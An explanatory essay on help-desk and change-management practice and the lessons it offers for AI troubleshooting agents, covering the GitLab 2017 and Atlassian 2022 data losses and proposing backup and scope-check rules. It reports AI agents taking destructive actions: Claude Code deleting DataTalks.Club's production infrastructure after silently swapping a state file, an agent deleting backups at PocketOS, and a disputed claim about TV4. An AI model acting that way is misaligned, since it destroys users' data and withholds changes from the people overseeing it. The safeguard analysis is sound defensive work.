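# What human IT support practice teaches about autonomous troubleshooting agents

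## How IT support works and what a troubleshooting agent does

IT support keeps an organisation's computers, accounts and networks usable, and repairs them when they fail. Most people encounter it through the help desk, the staff or software they contact first with a technical problem. System administrators run the servers, databases and networks that everyone's machines depend on. Ward (2026), in *Helping the helpdesk*, describes the typical process in 2021, in which a user submitted a request, a member of the IT team eventually dealt with it, and the next request came in. Many businesses first added AI to this process as a basic chatbot. Some now use troubleshooting agents, AI systems that investigate a technical fault and can run commands or change settings to fix it.

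Technicians can change other people's machines, and they work under rules about when to do so. The rules are easiest to understand as part of a technician's routine, so it helps to start with an ordinary fault.

### One ticket, from first contact to closure

Suppose a university employee opens her laptop and cannot reach the shared drive, a folder on a central server where her department keeps its files. Many help desks publish instructions for this problem. The University of South Dakota's *Unable to Connect to Shared Drive on Laptop* (2019) tells off-campus users to connect first to the VPN, an encrypted link between the laptop and the campus network. It then tells users to reboot and, if the drive is still missing, to call the help desk with the drive's name and the number on the laptop's asset tag. Normandale Community College's *Issues Connecting to Drives Off-Campus (Faculty/Staff)*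 (2020) adds a more informative test, which is to paste the server's address into the file browser. If the folder opens, the server and the network are working, and the fault is probably in the laptop's shortcut to the drive.

When the employee contacts the help desk, it opens a ticket, which records the problem and everything anyone does about it. Someone then has to classify the ticket. Miami University's *Incident Management Practice* separates an incident, which is an unplanned interruption to a service or a drop in its quality, from a service request, such as a request for access. The distinction matters for a missing drive because the employee may never have had access to the folder. In that case nothing is broken, and a technician who "repairs" the problem grants her a permission that nobody approved.

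Help desks usually sort their work into tiers. UC Merced's *Service Management* describes a model in which everything arrives at Tier 1, the service desk, and moves up if it is too severe or too complex. Passing a problem to someone with more skill or authority is called escalation. At Miami University, the first person contacted logs the incident, sets its priority and makes an initial diagnosis, while an expert on the particular service investigates further and makes the repair.

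The University of Tennessee, Knoxville's *Helpdesk Principles* describes what the technician does next. She finds out when the drive last worked and what has changed since, perhaps a password reset or an update. She also checks whether the fault affects one laptop, one building, or everyone on the VPN. If forty colleagues have the same problem, the cause is probably central, and she should link the tickets and flag a possible outage instead of repairing forty laptops. The extent of the fault also determines the scope of the repair, meaning the exact set of machines, accounts or data it is meant to touch.

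In this example, a technician is troubleshooting one employee's laptop. She connects by remote access, software that lets her see and control the employee's screen from her own desk, and writes down each hypothesis, the test she ran, the result and her decision. She also records what she did not change. If she only read the logs, she should note that in the ticket, because the next technician needs to know whether the symptoms come from the original fault or an earlier repair.

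Known faults often have a runbook, a written procedure that any technician can follow. The University of South Dakota article includes a small one in a section marked for IT staff. The technician creates a batch file, a short script that connects the drive, and then changes the laptop's role in PacketFence, the software that controls which devices may join the network. Each step affects one laptop, but the technician makes the role change in a system that the whole campus shares, where a mistake could affect much more than that laptop.

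If the runbook fails, she escalates. The University of Tennessee, Knoxville says the handoff should include her tests and their results, the logs, the suspected causes and what she needs from the next person, and it warns against "reassign and hope". Once the drive works again and she has recorded how she verified it, the ticket is "resolved". It becomes "closed" when the employee confirms that the drive works, or when a set time passes without a reply.

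### Three kinds of change

Change management is how an organisation assesses, approves, schedules and records changes to its systems. It is largely a way to distinguish changes that most people would want someone to approve, such as replacing a server, from those that few would want a committee to approve, such as reconnecting a drive on that server.

IT support's best-known vocabulary comes from ITIL, originally the Information Technology Infrastructure Library, a handbook of IT service practice that ITIL's *Evolving with confidence* describes as widely adopted around the world. Global Knowledge's *Announcing ITIL® (Version 5)* (2026) reports that a fifth version came out in January 2026. An unofficial summary, ITIL v5 Compass' *Change Enablement*, lists the same three types of change as the previous version of ITIL.

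A standard change is low-risk, frequent and pre-approved. Atlassian's *What is IT change management* gives the example of replacing a failing router with an identical working one. Someone assessed the risks of that procedure once, so nobody needs to reassess them for each router. Atlassian, which sells software for managing changes, adds that some companies report automating as many as 70% of their standard changes. These look like the natural first jobs for an agent, but the approval covers only the documented procedure. If the procedure doesn't work and a technician or agent departs from it, the approval no longer applies.

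A normal change needs its own assessment and approval. Moving to a new data centre and making a modest change to a website are both normal changes, though the move needs far more scrutiny. Traditionally, a change advisory board, a committee that meets on a schedule, reviewed all normal changes. Atlassian describes these boards as a frequent bottleneck, especially when their members work far from the systems concerned. ITIL itself now encourages peer review and automated checks for much of this work. The plan for a normal change should include a rollback, which returns the system to its earlier state.

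An emergency change is one that cannot wait, such as a fix during an outage. Metro State University's *Change Enablement* has staff speed up assessment and approval, then document and fully review the change. The category is easy to abuse because declaring an emergency speeds up approval. The university treats a high percentage of emergency changes as a sign of poor planning.

### Backups, snapshots and replicas

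Rollback is simple for a setting that somebody can change back, but harder for data, because no procedure can recreate data once the last copy is gone. Organisations therefore keep several kinds of copy that survive different accidents.

Microsoft's *What are redundancy, replication, and backup?* defines a backup as a timestamped copy that an organisation can use to restore lost data. A replica is a second live copy that software keeps in sync with the first so that it can take over if a disk or a building fails. A snapshot records data as it stood at one moment. To save space, it stores only the portions that differ from a base copy, as *Security Guidelines for Storage Infrastructure* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2026) explains. The snapshot is often useless if the base is unavailable.

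A replica can't replace a backup because replication copies mistakes too. If someone deletes the department's shared folder at ten in the morning, the replication software repeats the deletion on every replica, possibly within seconds. Last night's backup still has the folder, minus the morning's work. AWS's *Disaster recovery options in the cloud* similarly says that continuous replication may protect less well than point-in-time backups against corrupted data or a malicious deletion. Replicas that also keep old versions of each file provide some of the protection of a backup.

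In draft guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Chandramouli and Hibbard also recommend that disaster recovery copies not depend on production data, meaning the data in the live system that people use, and that servers not be able to change their own backup settings. Otherwise, anyone with full control of a server, human or agent, could destroy the data and its backups in the same session. They and Microsoft also recommend periodic test restores, since a faulty backup can look like a good one until somebody needs it.

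### Postmortems, and what they leave out

Many technology companies write a postmortem after a serious failure. Google's *Postmortem Culture* defines it as a written record of an incident, its impact, the response, the causes and the follow-up work meant to prevent a repeat. Data loss of any kind is a common trigger for one at Google.

Postmortems are "blameless" by convention. The writers assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had, and they look for the reasons why that information was wrong or incomplete. Google, which traces the practice to healthcare and avionics, argues that people who fear punishment hide problems. One of its engineers pushed a release that took down a critical service, rolled it back within four minutes, and received two bonuses from colleagues and a round of applause at a company-wide meeting. Blamelessness also affects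 what outsiders get to read. The working notes on a 2017 outage at the software company GitLab named the engineer who had accidentally deleted the data. The engineer had added the name and did not mind, but GitLab promised in its *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) to redact names in future.

Published postmortems are the best evidence available about many incidents, but they are a skewed sample. *Failures and Fixes* (2020) briefly reviewed 584 reports to find 15 incidents with usable accounts of how the incident happened and how people detected, investigated and mitigated it. Most public reports gave the cause and the fix but left out the detection and investigation. Companies also differ in how much they publish. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a test set for diagnosing cloud failures, excluded CircleCI, Notion and Alibaba Cloud because most of their reports lacked detail on causes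 and repairs. It also excluded Amazon's cloud business, whose reports were thorough, because there were only 17 of them.

Adaptive Capacity Labs' *What makes public posts about incidents different from analysis write-ups* (2021) offers the explanation that internal and public documents have different readers. Adaptive Capacity Labs argues that a public postmortem exists to build trust with people outside the company, which is a reasonable aim but a different one from working out what happened. Public reports tend to omit details needed to judge the rules of IT support, such as whether a technician checked the scope, or had doubts and kept going. Near misses are reported even less often, since a company has little reason to announce that somebody took a backup and then needed it.

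### The loop of a troubleshooting agent

An agent given the employee's ticket would go through much the same steps as the technician. The agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. Ordinary software gives the model the complaint, instructions and a list of tools, such as one that reads a log and one that runs a command on the laptop. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the software carries out the request and adds the output to the text. The model then writes its next request based on the longer text. This continues until the model writes a closing message or the software stops it.

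For the missing drive, the agent reads the complaint, then checks whether the laptop's VPN is connected and whether the server's direct address opens. If the address opens, the agent hypothesizes that the shortcut is broken. It deletes the old shortcut, creates a new one, and opens a file on the drive to check that the fix worked.

The software may not separate the inspecting and acting stages described above. If the agent has a tool for running commands, it can use that tool to list the files in a folder or to erase them. Some commands offer a dry run, which lists what the command would do without doing it, but someone has to choose to use it. A failure in the last step can be harder to notice. A command that finishes without an error message is weaker evidence that the problem is fixed than the employee opening her own file.

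### Where its permissions come from

How much damage an agent can do depends on whose permissions it uses. An organisation can give the agent its own account, so the logs record which actions it took. Administrators then choose what the account may do, ideally by least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access its task needs. This becomes risky when the account can do more than the person making the request. If an employee has no right to the payroll folder but the agent can grant access, the file server will accept the agent's command, and the only remaining safeguard is a check on who the employee is and what they are entitled to.

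An agent that runs under the employee's own login mostly avoids this, since it can open only what she can. But it can also delete anything she can, and the logs may well show the deletion as hers.

The third source is a stored access token, a string of characters that a service accepts in place of a password. Programs use tokens to connect to one another, and people leave them in scripts and settings files. The service generally grants the token's full rights to anyone who presents it, regardless of what its creator intended it for. An agent searching a disk for the cause of a fault can find a token and use it to reach systems outside its task.

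### The rules, and why an agent might strain them

Five rules run through all of this practice:

- Manage the change, which protects against alterations that nobody else has assessed and nobody can trace afterwards.
- Back up first, which protects against mistakes that nobody can undo.
- Confirm the scope with the user, which protects against a sound command aimed at the wrong machine, account or data.
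- Verify who is asking, which protects against impostors who use the help desk to get into someone else's account.
- Escalate, which protects against a person pressing on past their skill or authority, or leaving a serious problem to sit at the first desk.

All five rules developed around human technicians, and agents differ in ways that could weaken a rule or make it matter more, depending partly on how far a company lets its agents act alone. The obvious difference is speed, which Ward presents as a benefit, and it is one for a queue of missing drives. But an agent may send several more commands before anyone has read the first, whereas a technician typing them one at a time has a few seconds to notice the wrong server name on her screen.

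An organisation can also run many copies of an agent at once. Two technicians who misread a runbook will probably misread it differently, while a hundred copies of one model may well make the same mistake on a hundred machines. Peer review is also less effective when the reviewer is another copy, because it may well make the same mistake.

A technician who has worked at one site for years might know, for example, that the server labelled "test" has been running payroll since the last migration. A language model retains nothing from one ticket to the next unless the surrounding software saves notes and supplies them again, so it lacks whatever the staff know but never wrote down. This makes it more valuable to confirm the scope with someone who does know, and to record what changed and what did not.

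Finally, an agent has no personal liability. A technician who wipes a database may lose her job, and fear of that can make her stop before she presses Enter. An agent faces no such consequence, and the responsibility falls on the people who built it, deployed it or gave it access. It is hard to say how much this matters. The blameless convention rests on the view that fear is a poor safeguard, and Google argues for it on the grounds that organisations can fix systems but cannot "fix" people. An agent is a system, so its developers can change it after a failure, but they still need another way to make it hesitate where a technician would.

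## GitLab, 2017: the wrong server and the missing backups

GitLab runs GitLab.com, a website where programmers store and discuss their code. On 31 January 2017, one of its engineers deleted nearly all of the site's production database while trying to repair a replica. GitLab was supposed to have several kinds of backup, but its engineers discovered that night that some did not exist. GitLab described the search for backups in a postmortem published ten days later.

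### The evening of 31 January

The site's PostgreSQL database ran on one primary server, which handled the entire load, and had a replica, called the secondary. At about 17:20 (all times are UTC), an engineer who wanted to test a way of spreading the load over several servers took a snapshot of the production database and loaded it into staging, a copy of the system that GitLab uses for testing. An automatic job did this every night at 01:00, but he wanted newer data.

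Over the next two hours the load on the database rose until many users could not post comments. GitLab blamed spammers, but later found that one of its own background jobs had added to the problem by trying to delete a GitLab employee's account and everything attached to it. A troll had reported the employee for abuse, and staff had accidentally scheduled the account for removal.

Late in the evening the secondary stopped keeping up. A PostgreSQL replica follows the primary by reading its log of changes, and the primary deletes old parts of that log to save space. Under the heavy load it had deleted parts that the secondary still needed, and GitLab kept no archive of them. A PostgreSQL developer commented the next day, in EnterpriseDB's *Dataloss at GitLab* (2017), that the reported lag of 4 GB was at times normal and shouldn't have caused major concern. That is fair about the lag, but waiting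 would not have helped once those parts of the log were gone. The engineers had to rebuild the secondary by emptying its data directory and running pg_basebackup, a tool that copies the whole database from the primary.

One of them emptied the directory and ran the tool, which hung without printing anything useful. After a few tries, it printed an error that the primary allowed too few replication connections. The engineers raised that limit from 3 to 32, but PostgreSQL then failed to restart because of a different setting, the maximum of 8,000 user connections, which had caused no trouble for almost a year. They cut it to 2,000 and PostgreSQL started, but pg_basebackup still hung.

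The tool was behaving normally. It prints nothing while it waits for the primary to start sending data, which can take up to ten minutes. A colleague who was not around that evening knew this, but neither GitLab's runbooks nor PostgreSQL's documentation explained it clearly.

In a shorter account published the day after the incident, GitLab (2017) added that the engineer had meant to sign off at about 23:00 his time and was getting frustrated. At about 23:30 he guessed that the failed attempts had left something behind in the secondary's data directory, so he tried to delete the directory again, but ran the command on the primary. He noticed within a second or two and stopped the command, but only 4.5 GB of about 300 GB remained.

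### Why the backups were missing

In its first account, GitLab concluded that each of its five backup and replication techniques either did not work reliably or had never been set up. The postmortem lists four, one of which did work, though GitLab had not intended it as a backup.

The standard backup was a nightly job that exported the database with PostgreSQL's pg_dump tool and uploaded the result to Amazon's storage service. When the engineers looked there, they found nothing. The database ran PostgreSQL 9.6, but the job used pg_dump 9.2, which stops with an error when the versions differ. GitLab's software normally picks the right version by looking at the database files on the machine. The backup job ran on an application server, which has no database files, so the software defaulted to 9.2. The job sent an email about each failure, but the receiving mail server rejected these emails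 because they lacked the authentication that GitLab's own mail policy required.

The problem was visible in the storage folder, but nobody looked there because GitLab had not made anyone responsible for testing the backups.

GitLab also used disk snapshots in Microsoft's Azure cloud, but only for its file servers. It had never switched them on for the database servers because it assumed its other backup methods were enough. Restoring from a snapshot might have been slow anyway, since one earlier restore had taken over a week.

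Replication would have copied a mistake made inside the database to the secondary, but the engineer had deleted the underlying files, and PostgreSQL does not replicate that kind of deletion. A healthy secondary would therefore have survived, and GitLab could have switched to it. However, the engineers had emptied the secondary about half an hour earlier, as the first step of the repair. Until the rebuild finished, the primary held the only live copy, so a mistake on that server was especially dangerous during the repair.

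That left two snapshots made for staging, the nightly one and one the engineer had taken by hand at 17:20. Without the manual snapshot, the engineers would have restored the nightly copy and lost about 22 hours of work instead of six, so people are slightly too generous when they credit it with saving GitLab, as they often do. GitLab would probably have lost the database if there had been no staging snapshots at all.

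The manual snapshot worked because it was recent and because the engineer had loaded it onto a different machine, which his mistaken command could not reach. It was already in a running database, so his colleagues knew that it opened. Nobody had planned any of this as protection. The copy lacked webhooks, the addresses that GitLab.com contacts when something happens in a project, because the staging procedure removes them to keep the test system from contacting customers' systems by accident. To recover the webhooks, the engineers had to build a second database from the snapshot and skip that step.

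### Recovery point and recovery time

Administrators judge a recovery by two measures. The recovery point is how much recent work is lost, which they usually express as the time between the last usable copy and the failure. The recovery time is how long restoring takes.

One part of GitLab's postmortem puts the data loss between 17:20 and 23:30, which makes the recovery point 6 hours and 10 minutes. Another part puts the end at 00:00, which makes it 6 hours and 40 minutes, and the first account gives 23:25. GitLab does not explain the difference. Midnight may be a rounded figure, or the time when the site stopped accepting changes. GitLab estimated that it lost at least 5,000 projects, at least 5,000 comments and roughly 700 new user accounts. The code survived because GitLab stored it separately, and staff later used it to recreate the lost projects in a bare form, without their discussions.

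Recovery took about 18 hours. The database was back at 17:00 on 1 February, the engineers finished restoring webhooks and checking the system around 18:00, and GitLab announced that the site was online at 18:14.

Copying the data from staging to production took up most of that. GitLab says the copy took around 18 hours and blames staging's cheap disks, which Azure limited to around 60 megabits per second. These figures don't quite fit together:

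- At 60 megabits per second, 300 GB (2.4 million megabits) takes 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours.
- A copy that takes 18 hours moves only about 37 megabits per second.
- The engineers' notes have them connecting the staging disk to production at 00:55, which leaves about 16 hours before the database was back, or 41 megabits per second.

Either the disks ran well below their limit or there was more than 300 GB to copy. GitLab had chosen the slow disks to save money, which was reasonable for a test system. It had not expected to run a recovery from them.

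### A lost television season in 2026

Backups still fail when people need them. In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 confirmed that the second season of the reality competition *The Challenge Sverige*, due to start on 22 November, would move to 2027 because the finished edit had disappeared. The cause of the deletion is disputed.

The newspaper *Aftonbladet* broke the story on 14 October, citing unnamed sources. Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, summarised its report the same day. The sources said that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to the server holding the edited material, and that the agent had permanently deleted the whole project, destroying many hundreds of days' work. TV4's press officer confirmed a "technical failure" and said he did not know of any claim about AI. Örn's headline still stated as fact that an AI agent had deleted the season,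 while Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated the claim as disputed from the first day.

Gil (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, reports that TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, at first called the cause unclear but doubted that an agent had acted independently. TV4 later told *Aftonbladet* that its investigation had found the cause was "the human factor" at the production company and "not AI". By 19 October the trade press was leading with the denial, as Priestley (2026) did in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*.

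The lost edit, the delay and the failed backup therefore come from TV4's own statements. Only anonymous sources mention an agent, and the one party that says it investigated denies that AI was involved. Giving an agent too much access would also be a human error, but "not AI" seems to exclude that explanation. Gil mentions a July 2026 post in which Matt Shumer, a tech investor, said OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. Such incidents make the original claim plausible, but they are weak evidence that an agent deleted TV4's files.

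The backup would have failed no matter who or what did the deleting, and Lindqvist called this the big problem. The raw footage survived, so the editors could start again, but the recovery point was in effect the first day of editing. The premiere slipped by at least 40 days.

### Recoverable mistakes or forbidden commands

After the 2017 outage, GitLab preferred an environment in which people can make mistakes and recover quickly over one that tries to stop engineers from running dangerous commands. It argued that replacing rm, the standard Linux command for deleting files, with a safer version would protect only against an accidental rm, and not against a corrupted disk or the many other ways to lose data. It did plan one small preventive measure, a clearer command prompt to show engineers which server they were typing on.

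The approach helped GitLab in October 2018, when a user deleted a label from one of its main projects, along with the label's links to discussions and proposed code changes. By then, as GitLab's *How we used delayed replication for disaster recovery with PostgreSQL* (2019) explains, the company kept a replica that deliberately ran eight hours behind production. The engineers paused the replica before the deletion reached it, moved it forward to just before the deletion, and copied the label and its links back into production. This took 90 minutes, whereas just fetching a full backup, which had grown to about 2 TB, would have taken roughly five hours.

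The case against forbidding commands seems stronger for an agent that can issue many commands a minute than for a person. An engineer who finds that rm is blocked will probably stop and ask why, but an agent may write a short script that deletes the same files. Whoever maintains the list of forbidden commands has to anticipate every such alternative.

The case for relying on recovery is weaker, because an agent can make many changes between backups. An agent that made ten changes a minute would make 3,700 in GitLab's window of 6 hours and 10 minutes, and even with hourly backups it could make 600 between one backup and the next. If the harmful change came early, restoring the backup would also discard the useful changes that followed, and someone would have to work out which to repeat. An agent therefore needs a copy made before each risky step, in addition to scheduled backups.

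Recovery also requires someone to notice the damage. GitLab's engineer noticed almost at once because he was watching the screen and knew which server it should have shown. If an agent deletes the wrong folder at midnight and closes the ticket, the loss may go unnoticed until morning, by which time a replica running eight hours behind has copied the deletion. GitLab's *Deleted Project Restoration* gives a quick procedure for deletions less than eight hours old and a much longer one for the rest.

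The most serious objection to relying on recoverable mistakes is that an agent may be able to delete the backups too, as one did in 2026 at the software company PocketOS. GitLab's argument therefore holds for agents as a general policy, but it depends on at least one firm prohibition, that the agent must not be able to delete the backups.

Restoring data is itself risky. The University of Cambridge, which ran its own installation of GitLab, lost data in March 2019 while automating its backup and restore procedures. The university's *GitLab Data Loss Incident Report* attributes the loss to a programming error involving the default target. The live site lost nearly 22 hours of data. Staff later found a backup made 11 minutes before the failure, but they found it about an hour too late. The live database had already changed, so they could offer the newer data only on a separate copy of the site.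 An agent, or the person supervising it, should know where the newest backup is before the work starts.

### A backup rule for agents

These cases suggest that before an agent deletes or overwrites data, there should be a fresh copy, stored where the agent cannot delete it with the access granted for the task, and made by a method that someone has already used for a successful restore.

The software around the agent should enforce the rule for every deletion, whatever the agent has concluded about the target. GitLab's engineer believed he was removing an empty directory from a server with no data. He would have seen no reason to back it up, so a rule that relied on his judgement would not have helped. A check of the directory's size would have helped, because the directory held 300 GB.

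Administrators can protect the copy by letting the agent's account create backups but not delete them. Soft delete, which keeps deleted data recoverable for a set time, adds further protection. GitLab's current backup policy sets that time at seven days. The policy also calls for an alert whenever a backup is missing, an improvement on 2017, when GitLab relied on the failing job to report its own failure.

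Testing a backup has to go further than reading a success message. GitLab now restores its main databases into a new instance every day and runs queries on the result. Every hour, it restores a randomly chosen disk of code repositories and checks it for recent work. A comment in GitLab's planning notes warned that auditors would ask how the company showed the restored data was complete. An agent can't run a full test restore before every command, but it can confirm that the latest scheduled test passed and that the new backup is about the right size. Checking the size is useful because some of GitLab's failed backups in 2017 were files of only a few bytes.

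Following the rule takes time and storage, and the amounts vary widely. For the broken drive shortcut on an employee's laptop, writing down the old address is backup enough. A full copy of GitLab's 2017 database, at the speed of its staging disks, would have delayed a repair by most of a day. A snapshot is much quicker, but it depends on a base copy, so it is better suited to small mistakes than to the loss of a whole disk.

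Frequent backups also take up storage. GitLab's current policy is to make a full backup every hour and keep those of its main databases for 14 days, which comes to 336 backups. If each were a complete copy of a 300 GB database, they would fill about 100 TB, though storing only the changes would greatly reduce that. Test restores need spare machines, and one task in GitLab's *[META] Restore appreciation day further improvements* was to shut these down automatically to save money.

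If an agent emails the wrong customers, makes a payment or publishes private data, restoring a backup changes only the organisation's own record of the action. GitLab had to allow for this in 2017, so before reopening the site, its engineers moved every ID counter in the database forward by 100,000 to prevent new items from reusing the IDs of lost ones. Otherwise, a link saved on the evening of 31 January might have opened a stranger's project. The consequences could be worse with payments, because a database restored to an earlier hour shows a recent payment as still due, and an agent working from it might well pay again.

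## Atlassian, 2022, and DataTalks.Club, 2026: deleting the wrong things

GitLab's engineer ran a sensible command on the wrong server. In April 2022, Atlassian engineers ran a tested script on the right system but gave it the wrong list, and it deleted 883 customer sites. In February 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free data courses, while its founder thought the agent was removing duplicates. At both Atlassian and DataTalks.Club, somebody had considered the command beforehand but hadn't checked which objects it would delete.

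### Atlassian: site IDs in place of app IDs

Atlassian makes Jira, which teams use to track work, and Confluence, which they use to share documents. It groups each customer's products in a container called a site. In 2021 Atlassian finished integrating an add-on called Insight into one of its Jira products. It no longer needed the standalone app, so it decided to delete the app from every site that still had it. Atlassian (2022) described what went wrong in a post-incident review.

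The team that requested the deletion should have given the team carrying it out the ID of each old app, but it gave them the IDs of the sites where the apps were installed. The script sent its requests to an API, an interface through which programs give each other instructions. This API accepted both kinds of ID and deleted whichever app or site the ID belonged to, without warning which it was about to delete.

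Peer reviewers checked which part of the API the script called and how, but not what the IDs referred to. A test in staging could not reveal the mistake either, because the IDs did not exist there. The engineers then ran the script in production on 30 sites, where it removed only the app. They had collected those 30 IDs before the misunderstanding, so this successful trial tested the script but not the list of IDs they used next.

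The script started on that list at 07:38 UTC on 5 April and finished at 08:01. It deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers, about 38 sites a minute. The first complaint came in at 07:46. At that rate, more than 550 of the sites would still have existed. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the script used a standard deletion workflow. Staff didn't connect the complaint to the script until 08:53.

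The script also ran in the wrong mode. It could mark something for deletion, which allowed recovery, or delete it permanently, which Atlassian sometimes has to do for legal compliance. TechRadar (2022) and iTnews' *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"* quote a statement in which the company's technology chief, Sri Viswanath, blamed "the wrong execution mode and the wrong list of IDs". The later review leaves out the mode, although its first promise, to make soft delete universal, addresses that problem.

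Atlassian had good backups, and says no customer lost more than five minutes of data. Some customers still waited up to 14 days for their sites, because the company had only practised restoring a few at a time. Its first method created a new site with new IDs for each lost one. This took about 70 steps and 48 hours per batch, and would have taken three weeks for all the sites. On 9 April the engineers proposed restoring sites under their old IDs, which removed over half the steps. They recovered 771 of the 883 sites that way. The script had also deleted customers' contact details, and the support form required the address of an existing site, so many customers could not report the problem and Atlassian could not reach them.

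In August 2022, Atlassian reported that it had reduced the number of services able to make such deletions (Atlassian, 2022). Its November 2022 update announced a delay before a site's deletion takes effect. In another clean-up, Atlassian deleted active internal domain names while removing unused ones, which disrupted its cloud products for customers everywhere. This mistake was easier to reverse, and Atlassian rolled back the change and resolved the incident in just under three hours.

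### What Terraform's state file does

The DataTalks.Club deletion depended on a detail of Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for setting up servers, networks and databases. An administrator writes a configuration that describes what should exist. `terraform plan` lists the changes needed to match it, and `terraform apply` makes them.

Terraform also needs a record of which real objects it already manages. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* explains that this record, called the state, links each item in the configuration to a real object. For example, an entry might link a server called "foo" in the configuration to the Amazon machine with the ID i-abcd1234. By default the state is a file in the folder where someone runs Terraform, though HashiCorp recommends that teams keep it in shared remote storage. If the file is missing, Terraform has no record of the existing objects and plans to create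 them all again.

The command `terraform destroy` removes everything that Terraform is managing. HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* notes that people will not usually want to do this to long-lived production systems. It also describes a dry run, `terraform plan -destroy`, and the `-target` option, which limits the deletion to a chosen resource and its dependencies. Without `-target`, the command does not name what it will delete. That depends on the state file in the folder, so the same command can remove three test servers or a company's entire infrastructure.

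### DataTalks.Club: removing the duplicates

Alexey Grigorev, who founded DataTalks.Club, used Terraform to run its course platform on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The platform's database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to move a new project's website to AWS. Grigorev says in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* that Claude advised him to keep the two projects separate. But he wanted them to share a network to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, so he told Claude to add the new site to the existing Terraform setup.

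He had recently changed laptops, and the state file was still on the old one, though he had assumed it was in remote storage. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalls that the plan listed about a hundred new resources when he expected five or six. He noticed this, but he had switched off the agent's permission checks, so Claude was already applying the plan while he was thinking about it. By the time he stopped it, Claude had created some duplicates alongside the real infrastructure.

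Grigorev told Claude to delete only the new resources, leave production alone and show him the list first. Claude used AWS's command-line tool to identify the duplicate resources and started deleting them. Meanwhile, he fetched an archive containing the old state file from the other laptop and pointed Claude to it, so that Claude could compare the new resources with the old. He wrongly thought the clean-up had finished, and did not notice that Claude had unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which covered the live course platform.

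Claude then reported that it could not finish the job one resource at a time and would use `terraform destroy`, which would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev's two accounts differ a little on how far he agreed. He writes in his article that the idea looked logical and he did not stop the agent. In the interview he remembers thinking "let's nuke it", and according to Rootly's summary he approved the command. The difference hardly matters, because permission checks were off and Claude would go ahead unless he interrupted it. Either way, he believed he was allowing it to remove the duplicates.

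The command deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the rest of the production system. AWS deleted the automated snapshots along with the database, which Grigorev had not known it would do. He upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his bill, and AWS staff found a snapshot that was not visible in his account. As at GitLab, the data was recovered from a copy that its owner had not planned to rely on. AWS restored the snapshot 24 hours after the deletion, and one table alone held 1,943,200 rows.

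Fortune (2026) put the root cause down to "a small setup mistake on a new laptop", which explains the duplicates but not the deletion. While the old state file was missing, `terraform destroy` could have removed only what Terraform had created that evening. The command became dangerous when Grigorev corrected his mistake by bringing the file back.

Grigorev blames himself and not Claude, which seems right about responsibility but is less helpful for understanding what went wrong. Claude had replaced the state file, and a careful technician would have mentioned that before proposing a command whose effect depended on it.

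### Checking the command but not its target

Atlassian's reviewers correctly concluded that the script called the API properly, and Grigorev was right that Terraform was a sensible way to remove things Terraform had made. But a list of IDs determined what Atlassian's script would delete, and a state file determined what Grigorev's command would delete. Nobody looked at either one immediately before the deletion.

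Atlassian's engineers had tried the script on 30 sites, and Grigorev had asked for a list before the first round of deletions. The inputs then changed, but everyone carried on as if those checks still applied. A check on a deletion no longer applies once anything that determines what gets deleted has changed, even if the command stays the same.

### A scope check, step by step

Before a troubleshooting agent deletes or overwrites anything, it could go through four steps:

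1. Restate the task in the user's own terms, including what should still be there afterwards, and write down the expected number and kind of objects.
2. Do a dry run with the exact inputs of the real command, and list every object affected by name, kind, age and number.
3. Compare that list with the expectation from the first step.
4. If they do not match, stop without deleting anything and ask.

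The first step is a read-back, as when a pilot repeats an air traffic controller's instruction so that the controller can catch mistakes. It works best when it states what the action will do. If Atlassian's second team had replied "we will delete these 883 IDs", the first team might well have agreed, since it had supplied them. "We will delete 883 customer sites, with everything in them" would probably have stopped the job.

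Checking only the number of objects to be deleted is not enough. Atlassian's engineers would have expected to delete about one app per site, so a count of 883 would have looked right even though the objects were the wrong kind. Names can also mislead. Grigorev's duplicates came from the same configuration as the originals, so the two could have looked identical in a list that used Terraform's names. Checking their ages would have revealed the difference, because the duplicates were about an hour old and the course platform had been running for years.

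The expectation has to come before the list, because an agent or a person who sees the list first may adjust their account of the task to fit it. The agent should take the expectation from the ticket or the user, since an estimate based on the state file would repeat any error in that file.

The target should not be able to change between the check and the deletion. Terraform can save a plan to a file and later apply exactly that plan. Since `terraform destroy` does not accept a saved plan, an agent would need to save a plan with `terraform plan -destroy` and apply it. If someone replaces the state file in between, Terraform should reject the saved plan as out of date.

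### An invented example: 12 duplicates and 47 resources

Suppose an events manager reports that Tuesday's deployment of her sign-up website ran twice. Her ticket asks the help desk to remove the 12 extra copies it created. The agent restates the task as removing 12 servers and load balancers created on Tuesday afternoon, while keeping the website up and all its sign-ups intact. It then does a dry run, which lists 47 resources.

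| | Expected from the ticket | Listed by the dry run |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 12 | 47 |
| Created | Tuesday afternoon | 12 on Tuesday, 35 earlier |
| Kinds | Servers and load balancers | The same, plus a network and a database |
| Stored data | None | Every sign-up since 2023 |

Any of the four rows would be reason enough to stop. The agent summarizes the problem for the manager rather than sending all 47 names: "You asked me to remove 12 copies. The command I was going to use would also delete the live website and every sign-up since 2023. I have not deleted anything. Should the website and its sign-ups stay?"

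She can answer that without knowing what a load balancer is. The agent learns what she wants from her answer, but not why the command covers 35 extra resources. For that it would ask an administrator, who might find that the duplicates and the live website share a state file. The agent could then use `-target` to select the 12 copies. Because that option also selects their dependencies, the agent would have to repeat the dry run and go ahead only if the list contained exactly those 12.

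The agent should also stop if the list is shorter than expected. If the dry run found only nine copies, a colleague might already be partway through the same job.

### Whether users can answer, and whether agents ask

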